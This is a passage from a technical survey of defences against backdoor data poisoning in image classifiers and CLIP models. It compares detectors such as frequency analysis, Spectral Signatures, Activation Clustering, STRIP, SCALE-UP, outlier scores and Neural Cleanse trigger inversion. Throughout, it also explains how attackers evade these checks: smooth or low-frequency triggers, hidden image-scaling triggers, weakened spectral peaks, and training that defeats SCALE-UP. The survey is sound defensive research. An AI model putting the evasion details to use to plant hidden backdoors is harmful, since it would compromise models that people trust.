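The test also fails when the signal lies only in a combination of pixels. If two distant pixels are both bright in half the poisoned images and both dark in the other half, neither pixel's average changes, so the defender would have to test pairs. A 224×224 image has 1.26 billion pairs, which raises the threshold to 6.5, and larger combinations quickly become impractical to test. Faint triggers are also harder to find, because the number of poisoned images the test needs is inversely proportional to the trigger's contrast. A fixed trigger that changes each pixel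 by 3% of the brightness range, like Gao and colleagues' sparse trigger, would require about 17 times as many poisoned images as the trigger in the example.

### Why whole-image measures miss small patches

A defender could also compute one number for the whole picture, such as its total brightness or its average difference from a cleaned copy. Addario-Berry and colleagues analysed the simplest such test, which adds up all the values. If K of N pixels carry a signal of strength c, the total scores cK/√N. A 3×3 patch with a contrast of two standard deviations therefore scores 0.56 in a 32×32 image and 0.08 in a 224×224 one. A test of only the patch's nine pixels scores 6 at either image size.

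This dilution depends on whether the patch grows with the image. If the patch keeps the same relative size, it measures 21×21 pixels in the larger image and the whole-image score rises to 3.9, provided the extra pixels contain independent information. Enlarging a small picture adds none. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) extends the result of Addario-Berry and colleagues to other kinds of noise, so the dilution doesn't result from assuming a normal distribution.

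### Frequency analysis and image width

A frequency transform also uses the whole image, but an experiment with one gives direct evidence that more pixels can make detection easier. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) used the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading across a sky, and high frequencies describe fine detail and sharp edges.

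Most of a natural photograph's energy is in the low frequencies. A small pasted square has abrupt edges, and its energy spreads over the whole spectrum. Because the frequency transform is linear, the square adds energy at high frequencies, where the photograph normally has little.

Zeng and colleagues trained detectors to tell clean images from images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. They tested the detectors on triggers from published attacks, none of which were in the training data. Half the test images were clean. On average, the frequency detectors found 98.5% of the triggered images. The table compares the frequency detectors with detectors trained on the pixels, using the white square trigger from *BadNets*. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

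| Dataset | Input size | Found, frequencies | False positives, frequencies | Found, pixels | False positives, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 90.5% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32×32 | 92.6% | 12% | 17.4% | 20% |
| PubFig (faces) | 224×224 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 72.3% | 66% |

The pixel detectors performed close to chance on the white square. This is consistent with the class-average calculation, because the detectors assessed each image on its own, without any information about what its class normally looks like.

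To study image size, Zeng and colleagues resized the PubFig faces to ten widths from 32 to 224 pixels. At each width they trained a linear detector, which only adds up weighted coefficients. It separated clean from triggered faces better at larger widths, and satisfactorily above about 160 pixels. They attribute this to larger images having more high-frequency coefficients in which the trigger can show. On 32×32 CIFAR-10 images, a linear detector found only 28% of the white squares, and finding 90.5% took a network with six convolutional layers.

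This result contradicts the general claim that higher resolution makes triggers harder to detect, but it is weaker evidence about native resolution. All the images were resized versions of the same faces. The detector also grew from about 6,000 weights at 32×32 to about 300,000 at 224×224. Zeng and colleagues do not state whether the triggers kept the same pixel count or grew with the image.

That last detail matters a great deal for tiny patches because the transform preserves total energy. The energy of a 3×3 patch is spread over 1,024 coefficients per colour channel at 32×32 and over 50,176 at 224×224, so each coefficient receives, on average, a forty-ninth as much at the higher resolution. If the patch grows in proportion to the image, the average energy per coefficient stays the same. The result therefore supports the view that resolution helps when relative trigger size stays constant,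 but it does not show what happens to a 3×3 patch in a large photograph.

One remedy would be to cut the photograph into 32×32 tiles and transform each separately, so that a patch inside a tile always makes up 9 of its 1,024 pixels. But a 224×224 image has 49 such tiles. If each had a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the detector would flag about two-thirds of clean images. It would need a much stricter threshold, which is the same drawback as testing many positions.

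The detector's accuracy also depends on what ordinary images look like. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it still found nearly all the white squares but also flagged about 63% of clean images. Fine-tuning on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 altered copies cut that to about 17%.

Attackers have since learned to avoid high-frequency traces. Zeng and colleagues made a smooth trigger that spread over the whole image and had an ASR of 97.9% on traffic signs. The original detector found 55% of these images, and 86% after they fine-tuned it on images with the same trigger. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes triggers in frequencies chosen for their effect on the model. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes an attack that penalises changes that show up in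 either the pixels or the spectrum. A high detection rate on the triggers of 2021 is little evidence of how well a detector would find these attacks.

An attacker can't hide a tiny patch by smoothing it. In a 32×32 image, a patch three pixels wide has to change within those three pixels, so it always contains high frequencies. The attacker can still lower its contrast or place it in a busy texture. In a larger image, a patch of the same relative size might be 21 or 96 pixels wide, which leaves room for soft edges.

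### Triggers that appear only after downscaling

So far, we have assumed that the defender searches the same pixels that the model receives. In an image-scaling attack, an image can look normal at full size but show something else once it has been shrunk for the model. This is possible because many resizing methods use only some of the stored pixels, and the attacker alters only those. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024×1024 to 224×224, for example, uses about one pixel in 21.

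Resizing can turn a sparse trigger at native resolution into a patch trigger at input resolution. To put a black 15×15 square in the model's input, an attacker needs to change only 225 separate pixels in the stored photograph, spread over a region about 69 pixels wide. The resizing method and the input size determine which pixels the attacker can use, so the defender doesn't have to search all possible sets of 225 pixels.

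*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) tested two ways to find such images. One uses the frequency spectrum, where the regular grid of altered pixels produces peaks at predictable places. The best frequency test compares the strength of the spectrum around those places with its strength elsewhere. An older method that counted peaks did no better than guessing, because ordinary patterns such as a radiator grille also produce them.

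One spatial test takes each pixel that the resizing method would use and replaces it with the median of its neighbours. It then shrinks both the original and the altered image and compares them. If the two small images differ, the original may contain hidden content.

Quiring and colleagues tested 585 attacked and 585 clean ImageNet photographs for each resizing method, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean images. When the attack replaced the whole picture, several tests were almost perfect. When it added a 15×15-pixel square, which covers 0.45% of a 224×224 input, the tests that compared whole images fell to about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Comparing the images patch by patch gave about 76%, and the best frequency test about 90%. Since half the images were clean and about 1% of those were flagged, the frequency test found about 81% of the attacks, and the patch-wise tests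 a little over half.

Quiring and colleagues ran one version of the patch-wise comparison on the shrunken images because, they explain, smaller images have fewer regions to compare, which improved detection. Trigger size also affected detection. A 305-pixel circle was easier to find than the 225-pixel square, but this advantage disappeared when they made the circle smaller.

An attacker who knows about the frequency test can evade it. Quiring and colleagues weakened the peaks that the test detects, which reduced its accuracy on small triggers from 87% to 49%, while the backdoor worked as well as before. The spatial tests are harder to evade, because an attacker who hides the change from the median filter must also alter the surrounding pixels, which makes the attack visible. For small triggers, though, an attacker might evade the patch-wise version by spreading the trigger over several patches.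 Quiring and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of test.

Resizing methods that give every stored pixel equal weight, such as area scaling, prevent the attack. These findings depend on the resizing software, not the network, so newer models don't make them obsolete. The attack is harder to hide when the image shrinks only slightly. A vision-language model that shrinks a 1024×1024 photograph only to 896×896 before cutting it into tiles would use about 77% of the pixels even with nearest-neighbour resizing, leaving few unused pixels to conceal an attacker's changes.

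The defender should run the main search at input resolution, on images processed with the same software, resizing method and cropping as in training. Only marks that survive this processing can plant a backdoor, and the smaller images contain fewer patterns that resemble a trigger by chance. If training uses random crops or tiles, the search has to include them, since they can preserve marks that shrinking the whole photograph would blur away. The defender should also check the stored images separately for scaling attacks, because the periodic traces these attacks leave exist only at native resolution. A dataset publisher who doesn't know how others will resize the images would have to repeat the search for the most common input sizes.

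## Screening images by their features and by how a model responds

Averaging the images of a class misses a trigger that changes position between images or depends on a combination of pixels. A network trained on those images may still learn the trigger, which then shows up in its features or predictions. A defender can therefore train a model on the untrusted dataset, look for images that produce unusual features or predictions, and then discard the model. This avoids searching over pixels, but it works only if the model has learned the trigger.

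### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned images in the features from one of a network's last layers. If the trigger shifts the features of all the stamped pictures in the same direction, the target class varies unusually strongly along that direction. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset and record the feature vector h of every image in one class.
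2. Centre the features by subtracting the class average h̄ from each vector.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred feature vector per row.
4. Give each image the score ((h − h̄) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes and retrain.

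Suppose a class has ten images, two of them poisoned, and the network represents each image with two numbers. The first reflects ordinary content and the second responds to the trigger. The class average is (0, 1).

| Images | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

The squared values add up to 8 for the first number and 40 for the second, so v points along the second number and the poisoned images score highest. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many images as the defender expects to be poisoned, which here means removing three images, including one clean one.

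If the same two poisoned images are in a class of 1,000, the squared values add up to 998 for the first number and only about 50 for the second. v then follows ordinary content, so the clean images still score 1 and the poisoned images score 0, the lowest in the class. For v to point at the trigger again, the trigger would have to raise the second number to more than 22, rather than to 5.

Tran and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and neither group's features have a standard deviation above σ in any direction, the method reliably separates the clean and poisoned groups when their averages are at least √(6/ε) · σ apart. That gap is about 11σ at 5% poisoning and 110σ at 0.05%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary, though the example shows that the gap needed does depend on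 ε.

This makes large datasets a bigger problem here than in the pixel search. If a class were a hundred times as large, an attacker could hide ten times as many poisoned images from a search that uses the class average. With Spectral Signatures and a fixed gap, the attacker can hide a hundred times as many, because detection depends only on the share of images that are poisoned.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger and 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In the hardest case, a grey pixel on pictures of planes labelled "bird", the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Those 57 were too few to plant the backdoor again when the network was retrained, and the ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data misclassified 1.2% of the same test images as birds. With 500 poisoned images and the same pixel, the method missed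 only seven.

Tran and colleagues also ran the method directly on the pixels, and it failed. Ordinary content causes most of the variation between photographs, so the direction of greatest variation has little to do with the trigger. The network's features suppress much of that content and amplify whatever helps predict the label.

Classes with varied images could cause the same problem in feature space. The researchers tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and still found every poisoned image in it. This was a mild test, though, because two kinds of animal are less varied than the images in a web collection.

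*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models trained across many separate devices, still uses this method, scoring images by their unsquared projection onto the top singular vector. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, an unsquared score can put the poisoned images at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top unless the software fixes the sign.

### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same features but group the images instead of ranking them. They take the output of the last hidden layer for every image in a class and compress each output to ten numbers. They then always divide the images into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that places each point in the cluster whose centre is nearest.

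In the class of ten, k-means puts the eight clean images in one cluster and the two poisoned ones in the other. The compression step is unnecessary here because each image is described by only two numbers. In the class of 1,000, splitting the clean images at (1, 0) from those at (−1, 0) reduces the distances much more than separating out the poisoned images would. K-means therefore produces one cluster of 499 images and one of 501, with both poisoned images in the larger.

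K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class is poisoned, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The quickest check is to compare the clusters' sizes. In the experiments, classes with 15% poisoning usually split 85 to 15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. The defender can also check the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and reaching 0.11 for clean ones.

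The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. For example, if stop signs were stamped with a trigger and labelled "speed limit", the retrained network classifies most of them as stop signs, but it still classifies real speed-limit signs as speed limits. The defender divides the number of images classified as their label by the number classified as the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. A clean-label attack could pass this check because its images show the target class.

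Chen and colleagues also suggest averaging the images in each cluster so that a person can inspect the result. In an average over the whole class, a trigger in 1% of the images keeps only 1% of its contrast. But if the clustering works, the average of the suspicious cluster shows a fixed trigger at nearly full contrast.

The method's clustering was 99.97% accurate on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs resized to 32×32, the method made no errors at 15% and 33% poisoning. The researchers tested nothing below 10% of a class, and on the traffic signs they could not plant a backdoor with so few images. These results therefore don't show whether the method works on a class with 0.1% poisoning.

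A very small trigger can also make clustering fail when many images are poisoned. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the features of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. This fits the results from Tran and colleagues, where the grey pixel left more poisoned images behind than any other trigger they tested.

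Training doesn't guarantee that the features of triggered images will be separate from those of clean ones either. To classify a stamped car as a bird, the network only has to move the car's features across the boundary into the region for birds, where they may end up far from the features of real birds or among them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the clustering on natural triggers, which are patterns that flip the predictions of a model nobody has tampered with. It found indistinguishable silhouette scores for sets of clean images and sets that included triggered ones.

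Abbasi and colleagues consider feature-based filters effective against many patch attacks that use wrong labels. That judgement is fair for the attacks in these experiments, where poisoned images made up a noticeable share of one class.

### Testing the model's response to altered images

A defender can also test images one at a time by altering the image or the model and checking whether the prediction changes. Researchers designed these tests mainly to protect models in use, but a dataset's owner can run them on the training images after training a model on them. The tests don't require a particular share of a class to be poisoned, provided the model has learned the trigger.

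STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, mixes other pictures into the suspect image. If the suspect is an ordinary photograph of a truck, mixing in a dog, a ship and a frog in turn makes the predictions vary. If it carries the white square, the model may go on predicting "bird" regardless of what else the mixture contains. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the class probabilities p:

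H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With ten equally likely classes, the entropy H is 3.3 bits. If the model gives "bird" a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally, H is 0.11 bits. The defender averages H over many mixtures and flags images with unusually low values.

Mixing weakens both the trigger and the photograph. In an equal mixture, the square loses half its contrast, so a faint trigger may stop working, in which case the test misses it. The square still covers the same share of the image area, and the calculation does not depend directly on resolution.

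*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead makes five copies of each image, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum value. The score is the share of copies that keep the original prediction, so an image classified as "bird" scores 0.8 if four of its five copies are still classified as "bird". The defender needs only the predicted labels. A few clean images from each class help to correct for classes whose ordinary images also keep their predictions.

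Cutting off pixel values at 255, the top of the usual scale, can erase a trigger. Multiplying by 3 turns every value of 85 or more into 255, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. A white square on a daylight photograph then disappears into a white background. A clean image made up only of pure black and white pixels has a different problem. Multiplication doesn't change it, so the model's prediction stays the same and the image looks suspicious. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) identified both problems.

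To avoid them, Hou and colleagues scale the model instead of the image. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each signal a and then apply a learned scale γ and offset β:

b = γ(a − μ)/s + β

μ and s are the signal's mean and standard deviation. The defender multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last such layer, then in the last two, and so on, which produces a series of increasingly distorted models. The score is the average probability that these models assign to the original prediction. On CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning, this probability fell for clean images as the distortion grew, but hardly changed for triggered ones.

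Parameters have no maximum value, so scaling them can't saturate a white trigger. But the defender needs access to the model's internals and a few clean images to choose which layers to scale. Standard vision transformers have no batch-normalisation layers, so the method would need adapting for them.

Guo and colleagues compared SCALE-UP with STRIP on two datasets. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In this comparison, SCALE-UP had access to 100 clean images per class.

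| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, TinyImageNet | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.947 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.475 | 0.501 | 0.925 | 0.946 |
| Different hidden pattern in each image | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

STRIP and SCALE-UP both detected patches well despite the saturation problem, but STRIP failed on the other two triggers. Both methods detected patches slightly less often on TinyImageNet, whose images are twice as wide as CIFAR-10's, but SCALE-UP did slightly better there on the other two triggers. Because the results are mixed and the datasets also differ in content and number of classes, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of resolution.

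An attacker who controls training can defeat SCALE-UP by teaching the model to classify brightened triggered images correctly. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUC to 0.467, but it also meant that a little random noise in the image often stopped the backdoor from working. An attacker who only contributes images doesn't have this control over training.

### Signals that appear during training

The trigger is often the easiest thing in the dataset to learn. Five hundred stamped pictures share one simple pattern and one label, while real birds vary in shape, colour and background. Early in training, the loss on the stamped pictures may therefore fall faster than the loss on clean ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Yige Li and colleagues published in 2021, records each image's loss at this stage and treats the images with the lowest loss as poisoned. It then trains the model to unlearn them.

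This seems to contradict the experiment by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, who found poisoned images among those with the highest loss. But their classifier was trained only on trusted images, without the trigger, while a model trained on the poisoned dataset soon learns to associate the trigger with the label "bird".

Trigger size affects how well this screening works, because models learn larger and more visible triggers faster, as Cinà and colleagues found. A faint or tiny trigger may take as long to learn as the birds, and then the loss on poisoned images doesn't fall early enough to distinguish them from clean ones. Clean-label attacks are also harder to detect from the loss, since clean pictures of easy subjects reach a low loss early too.

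Confusion Training, published by Qi and colleagues in 2023, prevents the model from learning ordinary content. The defender needs a small set of trusted images, gives them random labels, and trains the model on them together with the untrusted dataset. One photograph of a bird has the label "bird" while a similar one has the label "truck", so the shape of a bird no longer predicts anything. None of the trusted images contains the white square, so the model can still learn to link the square with "bird". The defender then flags the images whose given label the model still predicts.

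The method doesn't compare the sizes of groups within a class, so it doesn't share that weakness of clustering. But the model still has to learn the trigger from the available poisoned images. A trigger that resembles ordinary content is also a problem, because the trusted images may contain it. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses and some people in those images wear them, the random labels weaken the backdoor along with everything else.

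Several detectors need clean images that the owner of an untrusted dataset may not have. Meta-Sift, also from 2023, tries to select them from the dataset itself. A model trained only on clean images makes large errors on poisoned ones, because their labels or pictures don't fit what it has learned. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the rest. This requires two nested optimisations, because every change to the selection also changes the model trained on it.

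Finding a few thousand clean images is easier than finding every poisoned one. Meta-Sift can leave out any doubtful image, including many that are unusual but clean, and still build a trusted set. But if a few triggered images get into that set, a detector that relies on it could learn to treat the trigger as normal.

### Cognitive Distillation and the cost of a mask

Cognitive Distillation, which Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the model's output. If the image contains a backdoor trigger, such as a white square, the trigger alone may be enough to make the model predict "bird", while a clean photograph of a bird normally requires more of the image.

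The method gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 in a mask m, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a random colour. For an image x and its masked version x′, it minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β · TV(m)

where f is the model's output. The middle term keeps the mask small, and TV, the total variation, penalises masks made of scattered specks. The defender then ranks the images by the size of their masks.

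Unlike methods that only read features, this method optimises a separate mask for each image. The mask grows with input resolution, from 1,024 values for a 32×32 image to 50,176 for a 224×224 one. At 100 steps per image, a dataset of 2.3 million images requires 230 million passes through the model, each followed by a calculation of how to change the mask.

Higher resolution could make a small patch stand out more. If a clean image needs a tenth of its pixels to keep its prediction, that is about 100 pixels at 32×32 and about 5,000 at 224×224, while the patch takes up nine pixels at either resolution. But the penalty on specks and the limited number of steps may keep the mask from shrinking to nine pixels. Tests on models trained with captions have also revealed a more basic problem with the ranking.

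### Finding outliers among captioned images

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering process one class at a time, so they don't directly apply to captioned web images, which have no fixed classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used general methods for finding outliers instead. They trained CLIP models on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, of which they had only 2.3 million because of broken links.

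Their detector compares the features of each image with those of a random batch of 2,048 image–caption pairs. The simplest score, k-dist, is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, with k set to 16. Poisoned images lie close together in feature space, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains on average only 0.2 other poisoned images. A poisoned image's 16th neighbour is therefore nearly always clean and far away.

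The batch comparison works best when a batch contains few poisoned images, so their rarity helps the defender. Spectral Signatures, by contrast, needs enough poisoned images to dominate the variation within a class.

Some parts of the feature space are naturally sparse, so a long distance on its own can mislead. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares the distance for an image q with the distances for its neighbours o:

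SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

If the 16th neighbour of q is 0.6 away, while each of q's neighbours has its own 16th neighbour 0.3 away, SLOF is 2. A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the features vary locally, because volume grows as the radius raised to that power. With five local dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2⁵, so the DAO score in this example is 32.

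The table shows AUCs in per cent for some of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested. The patch measured 16×16 pixels. In the rows marked "clean-label", the patch appeared only on images whose captions already mentioned the target, a banana.

| Trigger | Image network | Poisoning rate | ASR | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Cognitive Distillation | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 27.9 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
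| Patch | Vision transformer | 0.1% | 99.8% | 29.2 | 8.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| Patch, clean-label | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95.0% | 63.5 | 48.7 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Patch, clean-label | Vision transformer | 0.07% | 19.0% | 57.8 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Blended | ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 75.9% | 60.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Blended | Vision transformer | 0.1% | 95.8% | 65.4 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 88.4 |

When set to catch 95% of poisoned images, SLOF also flagged 0.25% of clean images in the ResNet-50 patch test and 23% in the vision transformer test. The researchers suggest screening with a ResNet-50 and then training any other network on the cleaned data.

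Anti-Backdoor Learning did badly, most likely because an image's loss in CLIP training depends on the other images in its batch. Its AUC of 27.9% is worse than guessing, which means poisoned images tended to have a higher loss than clean ones.

Cognitive Distillation had a similar problem with the direction of its ranking. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images in CLIP models had larger masks than clean ones, the reverse of what happens in ordinary classifiers, so they reversed the ranking. This worked for the patch on the ResNet-50. The 8.4% on the vision transformer means that poisoned images usually had smaller masks there, so the original ranking would have worked well. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know in advance which ranking to use.

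The outlier search took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, while Anti-Backdoor Learning took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours. The search is fast partly because it compares each image with one batch instead of with all 2.3 million images, which would require about a thousand times as many comparisons. These times exclude training the CLIP model, which took roughly 100 processor hours, so a defender without a suitable model needs far more processor time for training than for detection.

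Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining reduced the patch attack's ASR from 100% to 0%, though removing 1% was enough. For most other triggers, removing 10% reduced the ASR to below 1%. The exceptions were an image filter, at 9.6%, and a combination of three triggers with different targets, at 15%. In the patch test, ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. By the standards of current CLIP models, these models were weak and trained on a small dataset, so the results may not carry over to an encoder trained on billions of pairs.

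Huang and colleagues also ran the search on the original CC3M, which nobody had knowingly poisoned. Many of the top-ranked pictures were placeholders for images that were no longer available. The researchers also noticed 798 similar pictures with the identical caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate that was enough for the patch attack.

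To test whether these pictures acted as a backdoor, they reconstructed a trigger from the trained model. When pasted onto ImageNet test images, this trigger made the model choose the cake caption 92.4% of the time. A trigger reconstructed from a public model trained on a larger collection, CC12M, had an ASR of 98.9%. As a control, they reconstructed triggers for the great white shark, which reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. The control is not quite fair, because the search for the cake trigger started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the search for the shark trigger started from random values. The result is still good evidence that repetition in web data can create something like a backdoor without an attacker.

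### Separating resolution, trigger size and poisoning rate

Resolution affects how much computation these methods need mainly through the forward pass, which turns an image into features. A convolutional network does about 49 times as much computation on a 224×224 input as on a 32×32 one. The resulting list of features has a fixed length, 1,024 numbers for the ResNet-50 that Huang and colleagues used and 512 for their vision transformer. Computing singular vectors, clusters or distances from these lists therefore takes the same amount of computation at any image resolution. SCALE-UP runs five extra forward passes per image and STRIP runs one per mixture, so they repeat the added computation of higher resolution in each pass.

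Even when every image yields features of the same length, those features can't reveal a trigger that resizing removed before the forward pass. Missing the trigger is harmless only if the final model resizes images in the same way. A final model that processes photographs in tiles, for example, may receive a small patch at full contrast, even though the patch was too faint for the screening encoder to learn. Anyone following the advice to screen with one network and train another should therefore give the screening network images at the same effective resolution and with the same cropping as the final model.

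If the trigger does reach the network, its size matters mostly because it affects how well the network learns the trigger. The full results of Tran and colleagues include 18 attacks on their standard network, each with 250 poisoned images. Their method missed at most one poisoned image in each of the 12 attacks with an ASR above 95%, and between one and 57 in each of the six with an ASR below 90%.

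Guo and colleagues enlarged the trigger on TinyImageNet, and the AUC of SCALE-UP fluctuated only slightly, staying above 0.93. In a separate experiment, they reduced the poisoning rate of one patch attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%, which lowered the ASR to below 70%. The AUC was still above 0.8 for all triggered images and above 0.95 for those that fooled the model, so the lower poisoning rate hurt detection mainly on images where the attack failed.

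Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering can also miss a few poisoned images when the network has learned the trigger perfectly. Guo and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues showing that an attacker can exploit this by poisoning fewer images.

In the outlier search, by contrast, k-dist detected the 16×16 patch with an AUC of 99.8% at 0.01% poisoning, 100% at rates from 0.1% to 5%, and 95.4% at 10%. SLOF's AUC fell to 63% at 10% poisoning, but rose to almost 100% when the researchers increased k from 16 to 256. A lack of poisoned neighbours can't fully explain these results, since a batch at 5% poisoning contains about 100 poisoned images, far more than the initial k of 16. Poisoned images may also lie further from one another than clean images do.

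The ASR also doesn't always predict whether the outlier search will work. In the clean-label attack on the vision transformer, the ASR was 19% and the AUC was a poor 69%. But a warping trigger on the same network had an ASR of only 12%, and k-dist found its poisoned images with an AUC of 98.5%. A feature-based detector can thus find poisoned images that have done little harm. One possible reason for the warping result is that the network memorised the relabelled training images without learning a trigger that works on new ones.

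These experiments mostly did not test small triggers in large photographs. Tran and colleagues used images of 32×32 pixels, and Chen and colleagues used digits of 28×28 and traffic signs of 32×32. Huang and colleagues used web photographs, but their patch had 28 times the area of a 3×3 square. A useful experiment would take photographs with high native resolution, keep the number of poisoned images constant, and vary the trigger size and input resolution independently. It would also have to report the ASR for each combination, to show whether a detector missed a working backdoor or a trigger the model never learned.

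## Recovering a trigger from a trained model

Feature-based screening needs the training images, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. But a backdoored model still responds to its trigger. Trigger inversion exploits this by using optimisation to find one small pixel change that makes the model assign every image to the same class.

Searching for a trigger takes longer at higher resolution and can fail in more ways. A tiny trigger isn't always harder to detect than a large one, because once the search finds it, its small size is evidence of a backdoor.

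### Neural Cleanse

Most later inversion methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting a model to classify photographs of dogs and ships as birds normally takes a large change to each picture. If the model has a backdoor for "bird", adding the white square is enough. The smallest change that works on all images should therefore be much smaller for the target class than for the other classes.

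The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class t, the method searches for a mask m, which has one value between 0 and 1 per pixel, and a pattern Δ, which has one colour per pixel. It combines them with an image x:

x′ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ

This is the formula for a blended trigger, but with a separate blend ratio for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays the same. Over the clean images, the method minimises

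ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · Σ mᵢⱼ

where f is the model and ℓ is the loss for class t. The second term penalises large masks. During the search, the method adjusts λ so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

Repeating this for every class gives a list of mask sizes s. The defender then looks for an abnormally small one using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

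anomaly index = |sₜ − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the nine harmless classes of a CIFAR-10 model have mask sizes of 60, 64, 67, 70, 72, 75, 78, 81 and 85, while "bird" has a mask size of 9. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so "bird" has an anomaly index of 62 / (1.4826 × 7) = 6.0. The next smallest mask, at 60, has an index of only 1.1. If we used the mean and standard deviation instead, "bird" would score 2.8, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

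Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2. Three of the six pairs used 224×224 inputs, so the method can work at that resolution. But the larger images also had larger triggers. The smallest trigger at 224×224 was 24×24 pixels, about 1% of the image area, and the other two covered 7%.

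The recovered triggers were often much smaller than the originals. The mask size was 171 for the 24×24 patch (576 pixels) and 311 for a square of about 3,500 pixels. The trigger recovered for the square was also in a different part of the image from the original. A defender therefore can't rely on inversion to show what the attacker's trigger looked like.

### Why the search changes too many pixels

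Neural Cleanse optimises four values per pixel, one for the mask and three for the colour. That makes 4,096 values for a 32×32 image and 200,704 for a 224×224 image. The optimiser adjusts all of them at once, so it doesn't have to try every patch position separately. But it can settle on a poor solution, and the form of the objective makes this likely.

One reason is that the sum of the mask values is a poor measure of how many pixels change. Altering ten pixels by 10% each adds as much to the sum as replacing one pixel completely, so penalizing the sum does little to concentrate the changes in a few pixels.

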